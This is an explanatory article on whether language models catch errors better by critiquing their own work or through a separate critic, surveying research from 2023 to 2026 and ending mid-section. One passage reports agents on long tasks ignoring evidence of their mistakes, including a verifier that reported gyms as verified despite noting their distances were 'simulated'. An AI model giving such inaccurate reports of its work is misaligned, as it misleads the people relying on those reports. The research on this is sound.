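# Language models criticising their own work versus a separate critic agent

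## What self-critique and a separate critic are

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, make mistakes. An easy way to catch some of them is to have a language model check the work before anyone relies on it. In self-critique, the model that produced the work (the author model) reviews it in the same conversation. With a separate critic, the reviewer is another running copy of that model, or a different model, that took no part in writing the work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how software developers increasingly pair two coding agents, with one drafting a program and the other reviewing it.

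The appeal of a separate critic comes mostly from human practice. Scientists send papers to peers, and programmers have colleagues read their code, because people go easy on their own work. It isn't obvious that this carries over to language models, since the critic may be the same model given less text. Doubts about self-critique are older. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer using only its own judgement, and found that accuracy usually fell. Both options therefore need evidence, and interpreting it requires some knowledge of what information a chat model has when it reviews something.

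### Weights, context and roles

A model's general knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. Anthropic, which develops Claude, calls this knowledge parametric memory. Everything else the model can draw on is text in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text the model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one.

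The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer's program normally sends the full conversation again with every request. A model instance is one run of the weights on one conversation. Two instances of the same model share their weights, so they have the same knowledge and probably many of the same gaps, but nothing from one conversation reaches the other unless a person or program copies it across.

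Each message in a conversation also carries a label. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives every message one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The assistant role marks the model's own messages. The model receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to open-source chat software, explains that special control tokens mark where each message begins and whose it is. The application sets these roles, and both OpenAI and Anthropic let developers send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. An experimenter can therefore put the same faulty answer under the assistant label or the user label without changing any other word.

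When the author model reviews its work in a later turn, it has the same weights and a transcript, but no separate memory of writing the work. It differs from a fresh copy only in the text that the developer supplies, and the amount of that text depends on the model. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer. Anthropic keeps that earlier reasoning in the conversation by default on its newer models but strips it on older ones, so self-critique on a new Claude model may include rereading the argument that led to the mistake.

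### From no separation to full separation

In the arrangement with the least separation, the model writes its answer and its verdict on it in a single response. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, call this the same-turn condition. With slightly more separation, the model finishes its answer and a later message asks for a review. Huang and colleagues did this with three prompts, which asked the model to answer the question, review its answer, and then answer again with the review in its context.

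A fresh context separates the reviewer from the conversation that produced the work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) proposes a method in which the reviewing instance receives only the finished work and a standard review prompt. Without the assignment, however, a critic can't detect that a tidy piece of code solves the wrong problem. A variant therefore includes the original request, which makes the review slightly less separate because it restores a little of the history.

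The critic can also be a different model, trained separately. Finally, it can have tools to run the code, open the web page or look up the figure. Tools provide facts that rereading can't, though an author model can use them too, for example to run tests.

These arrangements can differ in the role label on the work, the conversation history, the instructions, the model weights, and whether any new information comes in.

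| Arrangement | Label on the work | History the critic receives | Weights | New information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same turn | assistant | everything so far | same | none |
| Later turn | assistant | the whole conversation | same | none |
| Fresh context, work only | user | none | same | none |
| Fresh context with the request | user | the request | same | none |
| Different model | user | usually the request | different | none from outside |
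| Critic with tools | user | up to the developer | either | test results, documents |

The table has no column for instructions because a developer can change them in any row. An attack prompt tells the critic to look for faults, while other prompts ask for a balanced assessment, and many real prompts do some of both. For example, the critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model to be strict and skeptical, but also not to presume the answer is right or wrong, and to report an error only if it can identify a specific one. If a prompt like that accounts for most of a critic's success, the developer could have gotten most of the benefit without a second instance.

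Most comparisons are hard to interpret because they change several columns of the table at once. Replacing self-critique with a fresh copy of the model changes both the label and the history, and often the prompt. Khullar and colleagues address this by holding the work fixed and changing only how the conversation presents it. They also distinguish on-policy judging, where a model rates work it has just generated, from off-policy judging, where the work came from somewhere else, even if it appears under the assistant label. They treat a plain statement such as "you wrote this" as a separate manipulation from the label, since a model might respond to one and not the other.

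### Finding a fault, acting on it, repairing it

Any critique loop has three steps: detecting a fault, deciding to act on it, and producing a better version. A system can do well at one step and badly at the next.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured detection and correction separately, and found that GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors while a Claude model detected 10%. Yet both corrected errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper hypothesises that stronger models make deeper errors, which resist correction. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) also found a gap between detection and correction. On questions with objectively right answers, five models revised their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, which means they had some signal about where the mistakes were, but their accuracy barely changed.

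The middle step also fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined records of agents on long tasks and found 68 runs in which evidence against a mistaken belief or action appeared before the damage showed. Agents acted on the evidence in 7 of those runs. In 41, no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on as before. One verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

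With self-critique, one instance handles all three steps. A separate critic may only write comments, which improve the work only if the author model acts on them (uptake). The reviewer in Xiang and colleagues' experiment instead returns a finished program of its own. The author model therefore doesn't decide which changes to accept, and a bad reviewer can overwrite good work directly.

### When revision pays

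Revision can spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones, and the balance depends heavily on how good the first answers were. Let *a* be the accuracy before revision, *f* the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it spoils a right one. The right answers afterwards are the ones that were right and survived, a(1 − b), plus the ones that were wrong and got fixed, (1 − a)f. So:

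accuracy after revision = a + (1 − a)f − ab

Revision helps only if (1 − a)f is larger than ab, or, rearranged, if

f/b > a/(1 − a)

A critic with f = 0.30 and b = 0.05 lowers the accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, it fixes 30 of the 100 wrong ones and spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.885. The critic is six times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but at this starting accuracy f/b has to exceed 9 for the critic to help. With a model that is right half the time, the same critic raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.625.

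The required ratio rises steeply as a model's initial accuracy approaches 1, which makes it harder for critique to improve a model that already does well. Reitich (2026) derives the same condition in *Correction and Corruption* and gives a required ratio of 3 at an accuracy of 0.75 and 19 at 0.95. GPT-4 started at 0.955 on the school mathematics problems that Huang and colleagues used, so the ratio there must exceed about 21. Even a critic that fixed every wrong answer would lower GPT-4's accuracy on those problems if it spoiled more than about 5% of the right ones.

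The formula can be applied to the counts from the code review experiment by Xiang and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 106 of 116 programming tasks alone, so a reviewer of its drafts needed a fix rate more than 10.6 times its break rate to raise the total. OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5, as reviewer, fixed 3 of the 10 failures and broke 13 of the 106 successes, a ratio of about 2.4, and the total dropped to 96. When the roles were swapped, Codex solved 83 tasks alone, so Claude needed a ratio above only about 2.5. Claude fixed 26 of the 33 failures and broke 5 successes, for a total of 104. Claude did better as a reviewer on both rates, but it also needed a much lower ratio to improve on the drafts.

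Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, connect the formula to the three steps. They split *f* into the chance that a wrong answer triggers a revision and the chance that the revision repairs it, and *b* into the chance of a false alarm and the chance that the false alarm does damage. Suppose the critic in the 90% example gets its *b* of 0.05 by raising false alarms on 10% of right answers and spoiling half of those. Halving the false alarms would lower *b* to 0.025 and raise accuracy to 0.9075, even if the critic got no better at repairing wrong answers.

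That result is encouraging for better detection, but in the pipelines that *Detection Without Correction* (2026) studied, a detected fault led to another wrong output more often than to a right one. Methods that raise detection, such as debate or several reviewers, therefore send more items into a correction step that mostly fails. Claude's 26 fixes out of 33 show that correction can succeed more often than it fails. The outcome probably depends on whether the reviewer could have solved the task itself.

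If *f* and *b* stay constant from round to round, repeating the loop moves accuracy towards f/(f + b). This limit follows from the derivation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). For the critic with f = 0.30 and b = 0.05, it is about 0.857, whatever the author model's initial accuracy. In practice, the rates may not stay constant, since the errors that remain after the first round are likely to be harder to fix.

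The rates also vary for the same model, depending on what it is given. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When the same model also received a helper text from another model, it broke 100.

Formatting can also distort measurements of *f* and *b*. Scoring software has to find the final answer in a model's free text, and it marks an answer it can't find as wrong. If it can find the answer only in the second attempt, it may count a repair even when the reasoning never changed. Chen and colleagues separated the effect of formatting from the effect of changed answers. In the 12 pairings of model and task where unreadable answers were common, formatting accounted for more of the change in accuracy. Most of their models were small, and their test of larger ones was limited, but before-and-after accuracy figures deserve some suspicion unless the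 experimenters checked for this problem.

### Scoring a critic that only reports

Some experiments test only whether the critic detects faults and never produce a revised answer, so they need other measures. Precision is the share of the critic's reported faults that are real. Recall is the share of the real faults that the critic reported. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low if either is low. If a document has five faults and a critic reports four, two of them real, precision is 0.50, recall is 0.40 and F1 is about 0.44.

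Other critics give a rating, say from 0 to 10, instead of a list. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that such a critic rates a randomly chosen good piece of work above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUROC measures only the order of the ratings, so a critic that adds two points to every rating keeps the same AUROC but will pass more bad code if the pass mark stays the same.

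## Self-correction without outside feedback: the 2023 test by Huang and colleagues

In March 2023, three papers reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising them. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, comment on it and revise it, for up to four rounds. Over seven tasks, from writing dialogue to speeding up code, the revised outputs scored about 20 percentage points higher on average. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had an agent attempt a task, get a signal of success or failure, and write itself a note about what went wrong before trying again. They reported a 20% gain on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) prompted a model to find problems in its output and then revise the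 output to fix them. Their method, RCI, raised accuracy by about 7 points on school mathematics problems and about 15 on commonsense questions.

Huang and colleagues were sceptical of self-correction, asking why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct one the first time. They also noticed that Reflexion and RCI had used the answer key. In Reflexion's HotpotQA experiment, for example, the software of Shinn and colleagues compared each attempt with the known answer and passed the result to the agent. Someone with a real question has no such key, so Huang and colleagues ran the methods with the key and then without it.

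Huang and colleagues tested the models on GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (1,221 multiple-choice questions with five options each) and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which the models had to answer from memory. GPT-3.5 answered every question. To save money, they tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 on samples of 200 questions from the two larger sets. Of these three, only GPT-4 also answered the HotpotQA questions. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the review prompt on the larger sets was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." They then told the model to improve its answer based on those problems. Each model reviewed and revised its answers at most twice.

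### With the answer key and without it

When the software used the answer key, it stopped the loop as soon as the model had the right answer. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, and both models improved on all three benchmarks. Accuracy couldn't fall in this setup, because stopping at the right answer sets *b*, the chance of spoiling a right answer in the formula for revision, to zero.

Because the answer key shows which answers are wrong, guessing alone can also raise accuracy. Replacing GPT-3.5's wrong answers on CommonSenseQA with random picks from the options not yet ruled out would fix half of them in two tries, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5's own corrections raised it to 89.7%. GPT-4's corrections raised its accuracy from 82.0% to 85.5%, below the 91% that random picking would have given.

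Without the key, each model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
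| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | not tested |
| Llama-2 | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |
| Llama-2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

Some of these drops are tiny. GPT-3.5's score fell by one question on HotpotQA, and GPT-4-Turbo's fell by two on CommonSenseQA. GPT-4 got 13 fewer answers right out of 200 on GSM8K. But the drops for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA and for Llama-2 on both benchmarks are far too large to be noise, and self-correction didn't improve the score in any of the ten rows.

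The experiment did not have a fresh copy of the model review the same answers. It shows that self-critique failed on these tasks, but not whether a separate critic with the same weights would have failed too.

### How right answers became wrong

GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell 37.7 points after the first round of self-correction. It must have abandoned about half of its right answers, or more if it also fixed some wrong ones. One question asked what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person would result in. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "puncture wound". After the instruction to find problems, it generated the objection that fencers use blunted swords in controlled matches, and switched to "competition". Huang and colleagues think that this benchmark is especially vulnerable because its wrong options tend to be loosely relevant, so a model prompted for an objection can produce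 one.

Mathematics problems offer fewer tempting alternatives, and GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time on GSM8K. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than the reverse. In one case, it correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. On review, it got the same daily cost of $2.50 but multiplied it by 15 instead of 30.

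Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't properly judge whether their reasoning is correct. More generally, they argue that if the first prompt was good, the first answer should already be about the best the model can produce for it. A review prompt adds no information about the question, but the extra text can lead the model to a different answer. I think this argument goes a bit far, since checking a solution is sometimes much easier than finding one, but it fits the fencing example well.

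In *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues had already found almost no gain in mathematics, the only one of their seven tasks where this happened. GPT-4 gained 0.2 points and one version of GPT-3.5 gained nothing. Their ChatGPT critic missed too many errors, and 94% of its feedback amounted to "everything looks good". When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose above 5 points. ChatGPT at the time ran on GPT-3.5, so much the same model reported too few errors with these prompts and too many with Huang's. The prompt seems to have affected how often the model reported errors more than whether those reports were correct.

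### Does a different review prompt help?

These failures might have come from poor instructions to the critic. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, all milder than "find problems". In the default, which produced the figures in the table, they told the model that the answer could be correct or incorrect and asked for any serious problems. In another, they asked the model to determine whether its answer was correct and, if not, to find the problems. In the mildest, they asked it only to verify the answer and explain.

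None of the prompt wordings improved on the models' first scores. After two rounds, the gentler request to verify and explain scored higher than the other wordings for both models on both benchmarks. With this prompt, GPT-4-Turbo came within one question of its original score on both benchmarks, but Llama-2 still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% on GSM8K.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that Huang's prompts and settings caused the failure. They compared Huang's "find problems" prompts with two alternatives on six benchmarks. One alternative asked the model to check whether the answer was correct or incorrect. The other avoided even those words and asked whether "the response above provides the most appropriate answer". The averages, in percent and weighted by the number of questions, were:

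| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.84 | 69.07 | 73.50 | 75.93 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.09 | 80.52 | 86.66 | 89.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.15 | 55.97 | 55.75 | 56.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.79 | 62.10 | 71.78 | 74.76 |

This is a better test of the attack prompt than Huang's, because each model received all three versions. For three of the four models, telling the author model to look for faults made its final answers much worse. The neutral wording improved all four models' results by about one point or less. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 went from 75.92% to 76.00%, which is one more correct answer out of 1,221. Liu and colleagues report that the average gains are statistically significant, though they give no error bars.

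Their other condition is a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always takes the one it ranks highest. Liu and colleagues reason that randomness can change a verdict from "keep" to "change" even when the model rates "keep" as more likely. GPT-3.5 got worse at self-correction as they raised the temperature, while GPT-4-Turbo hardly changed. They think this is because GPT-3.5 usually stated its verdict before justifying it, whereas GPT-4-Turbo reasoned first, which left little doubt about the verdict that followed.

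However, temperature can't explain all of the results, because GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 still lost accuracy when Huang and colleagues ran them at a temperature of zero. The neutral prompt also differed from the "find problems" prompt in more than tone. It referred to "the response above" instead of "your previous answer", so some of its advantage might come from not telling the model that it was reviewing its own work.

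Despite their titles, the two papers largely agree. In both, telling models to look for problems lowered accuracy, and the most neutral instructions barely changed it, at least for the stronger models.

### When the review prompt contains part of the assignment

Huang's other objection is that the prompt for the first answer left part of the task unclear. One of the larger gains in *Self-Refine* was on Constrained Generation, a task in which the model must write a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts and is scored on the share it includes. Madaan and colleagues reported that self-critique raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0% to 67.0%. But in the first prompt, they didn't clearly instruct the model to use all the concepts. They then asked it in the feedback prompt which ones were missing, so it received part of the task only at the review stage.

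Huang and colleagues reran the task, which they call CommonGen-Hard, with a newer version of GPT-3.5. With the original prompts, the Self-Refine loop raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. The researchers then changed the first prompt to also ask for a reasonable paragraph that included all of the concepts, and the first answers scored 81.8% with one model call. Applying the Self-Refine loop to those better answers used seven calls and lowered the score to 75.1%.

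The comparison is imperfect because a paragraph has more room for 30 concepts than a sentence does, and a feedback prompt written for sentences may have encouraged the model to shorten its paragraphs. Still, most of the original gain plausibly came from telling the model what to do. The same problem can affect a separate critic. If only the critic's prompt contains the full requirements, the critic will seem perceptive when it is just better informed.

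### Later evidence

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and mostly agreed with Huang. They found no earlier work showing successful self-correction on general tasks with feedback from a prompted model alone. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, after large-scale training for it, and on some tasks that suit it unusually well. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (2024), Zhang and colleagues examined the failures more closely. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* lists wavering answers, bias from the prompt and effects resembling human cognitive biases among the risks that this line of work identified.

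All the models Huang and colleagues tested are now obsolete, and their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. Newer models make fewer mistakes in their first answers.

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, tested later models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, separates methods that use only the model's own judgement from those that also use tools or documents. RCI, the method closest to Huang's setup, gained 0.5 points on GSM8K on average and lost 3.7 on CommonSenseQA. Reflexion lost 18.8 points on GSM8K without its tools and gained 3.4 with them. Self-Refine gained 5.3 points, and Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes specific questions to check its answer, gained 5.8. But asking for step-by-step reasoning, with no review,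 gained 5.5.

The largest gains in CorrectBench, 22 points for Self-Refine and 19 for Chain-of-Verification, came on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. These gains call for some caution because GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%, yet the average before correction was only 18.6%. Something other than a lack of knowledge, perhaps unreadable answers, probably lowered the initial scores.

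Tie and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using Chain-of-Verification on HotpotQA, fixed 52.1% of its wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of its right ones. That is far better than GPT-3.5's result on CommonSenseQA. But Claude started at about 88% accuracy on HotpotQA, so those rates add 6.1 percentage points and take away 5.9.

They conclude that reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering, gain little from extra self-correction. This is plausible because such a model may already have checked its work by the time it answers. But the evidence is fairly thin. It comes largely from DeepSeek-V3, a general chat model that learned some of its reasoning habits from the dedicated reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B, another model in the same category, improved considerably on most of the datasets.

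### A more favourable result from 2026

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and found that self-correction mostly helped. It used different benchmarks from Huang's, so it isn't a direct replication. The clearest improvement came on Boolean satisfiability problems, where the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. Finding such a setting is hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it didn't change any right answers to wrong ones.

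On other tasks, self-correction again failed to help. On 400 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 51 wrong answers but changed 53 correct ones to wrong ones. In the word game Codenames, it changed its clue in 98.7% of turns and scored worse than with its first clues. Across the BIG-Bench subtasks, the models gained more where answers were easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65. The direction of this correlation is more reliable than its exact size, because two language models rated how verifiable each subtask was.

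Low starting accuracy also makes revision look good. On 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 initially got 22 right. During self-correction, it changed 17 of those to wrong answers but fixed 22 of its 178 wrong answers, so it finished with 27 right.

For the BIG-Bench questions without answer options, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine" and called for the exact string or number, while the critic's prompt called for a careful check of the reasoning. Part of the gain may therefore come from giving the model its first real chance to reason rather than from self-critique. The feedback prompt in Constrained Generation similarly supplied a missing instruction.

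The prompt templates also give the critic the first answer as a "proposed answer" or "proposed solution", along with the original question and new instructions. Huang and colleagues instead asked for the review in a later turn of the same conversation. The 2026 paper's critic looks more like a fresh copy of the model given the request and the work, although the paper calls its method self-correction. Its better results could come from newer models, easier checking or fuller prompts, but they could also come from removing the conversation in which the model gave its answer.

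## The same error shown as the model's own and as someone else's

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same errors in a model's own message and in the user's message to test the effect of the role label separately from that of the conversation history. Collecting natural mistakes would have been harder, since good models rarely fail on easy questions and different models fail on different questions.

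### One error in two places

The simplest item asks for the answer to 1 + 1. In the internal version, the user asks the question and the assistant's message already begins with "The answer is 3." Tsui leaves out the end-of-message marker, so the model picks up from there as if it had written those words, and can stop, elaborate or correct itself. In the external version, the user's message contains the same wrong answer, and the model replies in a new message. In both versions, the model succeeds if its final answer is 2.

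Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (share of errors corrected in the model's own message) / (share corrected in the user's message)

A blind spot of 1 means the model corrects errors only when they come from the user. A value of 0 means the source makes no difference, and a negative value means the model does better with its own text. If a model corrects nothing in the user's message, the blind spot is set to 0.

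Claude Sonnet 4, for example, corrected 97.4% of planted errors in school mathematics problems when they came from the user and 65.5% when they were in its own message. Its blind spot on those problems is 1 − 0.655/0.974, or 0.328, meaning its success rate was about a third lower for errors in its own message. Dividing by the success rate on user errors is meant to separate failing to use knowledge from not having it, since errors the model can't fix in either place don't increase the score.

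The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5 contains 286 trivial questions with answers that are off by one or reversed, such as naming C as the letter after A. GSM8K-SC contains 1,313 school mathematics problems, each with a worked solution into which GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake. The mistakes include misreadings of the problem, bad plans and arithmetic slips. PRM800K-SC contains 448 harder mathematics problems with genuine wrong solutions from a version of GPT-4. These errors are more realistic, but they still aren't the tested model's own.

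Tsui ran 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Phi and Mistral families, none of them in a reasoning mode. The average share of errors they corrected, in percent, was:

| Dataset | Error in the model's own message | Error in the user's message | Own message, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 49.9 | 91.0 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K-SC | 18.3 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
| PRM800K-SC | 20.0 | 62.0 | 50.4 |

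The blind spot averaged 64.5%, but the models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own message, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B each corrected one of 286. Two closed models, tested separately, also had large blind spots, averaging 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 41% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet corrected almost every trivial error in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own, so the gap isn't limited to weak models or hard problems.

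The gap also appears outside mathematics. In a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them, Qwen3-14B corrected 99.6% of errors from the user and 9.6% of its own. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or allowing longer answers to the harder problems didn't change the overall pattern.

The two versions of each item differ in one respect besides the label. The model is partway through a response when the error is in its own message, but it starts a new response when the error is in the user's message. Some of the gap between the versions could come from this break rather than from whose message contains the error. The version with the error in the model's own message, where nobody has asked it to check anything, is also closer to a model noticing its mistake while still writing than to self-critique in a later turn, where the user asks for a review.

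### Why models continue past the error

Tsui blames the training data. People who write example answers usually submit polished ones, and people who rate answers prefer polished ones too, so the training data rarely includes an assistant message that makes a mistake and then corrects it. By contrast, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a model for reaching the right result even if it backtracks on the way. Models trained like this use many more correction markers, such as "wait" and "however". Given a planted error in GSM8K-SC, the reasoning model QwQ-32B began its continuation with "Wait," 72.5% of the time.

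If a model can correct its own errors but seldom starts to, a short prompt might be enough. Tsui appended "Wait" to the planted error and let the model continue. This cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, which would leave about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on the two mathematics datasets. "Wait" adds no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to fix most of these errors.

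However, "Wait" also hints that something is wrong. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that always backtracked after "Wait" would not be penalised. When an answer might already be right, the same hint could lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, as the instruction to find problems did in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. The benchmark doesn't measure how often this would happen.

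Reasoning models had small and sometimes negative blind spots, even without an added "Wait". Adding "Wait" to an ordinary model brought it close to the reasoning model built on it. DeepSeek-V3 went from correcting 56.7% of the errors in its own message to 90.2%, compared with 90.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen3 models use the same weights with thinking on or off. Qwen3-14B corrected 84.3% of the errors across the three datasets with thinking on, but only 11.7% with it off. The training that taught the model to check its work evidently didn't carry over to the format without thinking.

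To test the training-data explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 5,306 reasoning traces that include mistakes and corrections. Its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. The model also improved on the mathematics datasets, even though more than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics. This suggests that it learned a habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics.

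The 76.0% figure slightly overstates the improvement. On SCLI5 and GSM8K-SC, fine-tuning also made the model worse at fixing errors in the user's message, which shrinks the measured blind spot even if the model gets no better at fixing its own. On GSM8K-SC, the share of errors it fixed in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, but the share it fixed in its own message rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, so most of the change comes from better self-correction.

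The most direct evidence about the label comes from models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model processes text. Tsui found a direction in these activations, called the conversational-role direction, that distinguishes a model's state when the error is in its own message from its state when the error is in the user's. Steering means adding or subtracting such a direction while the model runs. This changes the model's internal state but not the text of the conversation.

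Tsui steered two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, towards the state associated with the user's message. At a moderate strength, this raised Llama's correction rate on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%. Steering by the same amount in a random direction left the rate at 1.9%, and steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. Tsui computed the direction from the school mathematics problems, but it also raised correction rates on the other datasets, except for Qwen on SCLI5, where Qwen had little blind spot to remove. At the highest strength, Llama occasionally wrote the header that begins an assistant message before correcting the error, as if the preceding text were a user's message.

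Steering shows that the models' representation of whose text they are reading affects whether they correct it. But steering closed only part of the gap, since Llama corrected 65.2% of the same errors when they really were in the user's message. "Wait" barely moved either model along the conversational-role direction, so the word must work mostly through another mechanism. A model can start correcting because the text seems to be someone else's or, whatever the label, because a cue prompts it to reconsider.

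The preprint *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) gives a more abstract explanation, tracing the blind spot to errors that grow as they pass through the model's calculations. It expresses this growth as a spectral radius, ρ, of at least 1. Its account of "Wait" is inconsistent, because a correction marker has to exceed a threshold of (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is zero or negative wherever the theory predicts a blind spot, so even the weakest marker should work.

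### Planted errors and a model's own errors

In the 2026 version of the paper, Tsui describes the 64.5% figure as a property of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use. The benchmark also doesn't support reading it as the share of mistakes that a model could fix if someone else presented them.

The same version includes a test on real mistakes. Tsui took wrong answers that three small models had written and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own in a user message. The answers came from two existing collections, ProcessBench, which covers mathematics, and RewardBench 2, which also covers factual questions. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these answers, depending on the model and the collection.

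Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the planted errors in GSM8K-SC when they came from the user, but only 6.4% of its own errors in ProcessBench. Part of the gap is due to difficulty, because ProcessBench includes olympiad problems. Excluding the two hardest sources, however, raises the correction rate for its own errors only to 12.5%.

The model's knowledge probably accounts for most of the rest. A planted error is usually one the model wouldn't have made, such as a slip in a problem it can solve. Its own errors occur mostly where it misunderstands the question or doesn't know the method, and it still lacks that knowledge when the error is labelled as someone else's or when a fresh copy with the same weights does the checking.

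The two figures also measure different things. The blind spot is the share of the model's success at fixing a user's errors that it loses when the same errors appear as its own. The 4.3% to 10.8% is the share of the model's own uncorrected mistakes that it fixes when they appear as the user's. For these mistakes, the blind-spot formula would give 100% if the model fixed even one, because it had corrected none of them the first time, so the result would not measure how many it can fix.

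Tsui calls the 4.3% to 10.8% a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. A model that failed to fix an error in a single attempt might have fixed it with a better prompt or a longer attempt. The samples are small, with 76 to 274 wrong answers each and margins of error of roughly three to five percentage points.

The test on real mistakes is more relevant to someone choosing between self-critique and a fresh copy. It gives a rough value for *f*, the chance that a review fixes a wrong answer, when the main change is the label. If *f* is 0.10, near the top of the range, and the author model is right 90% of the time, the review helps only if it spoils fewer than about 1.1% of the right answers. The test had only wrong answers, so it can't be used to estimate *b*, the chance of spoiling a right one. Larger models may well do better, since the three that Tsui used here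 have only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### A wrong step in an agent's reasoning

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment with agents, which work through a task in several steps and may use tools. Unlike Tsui, they asked the model to check its reasoning in every condition, so their baseline is much closer to ordinary self-critique.

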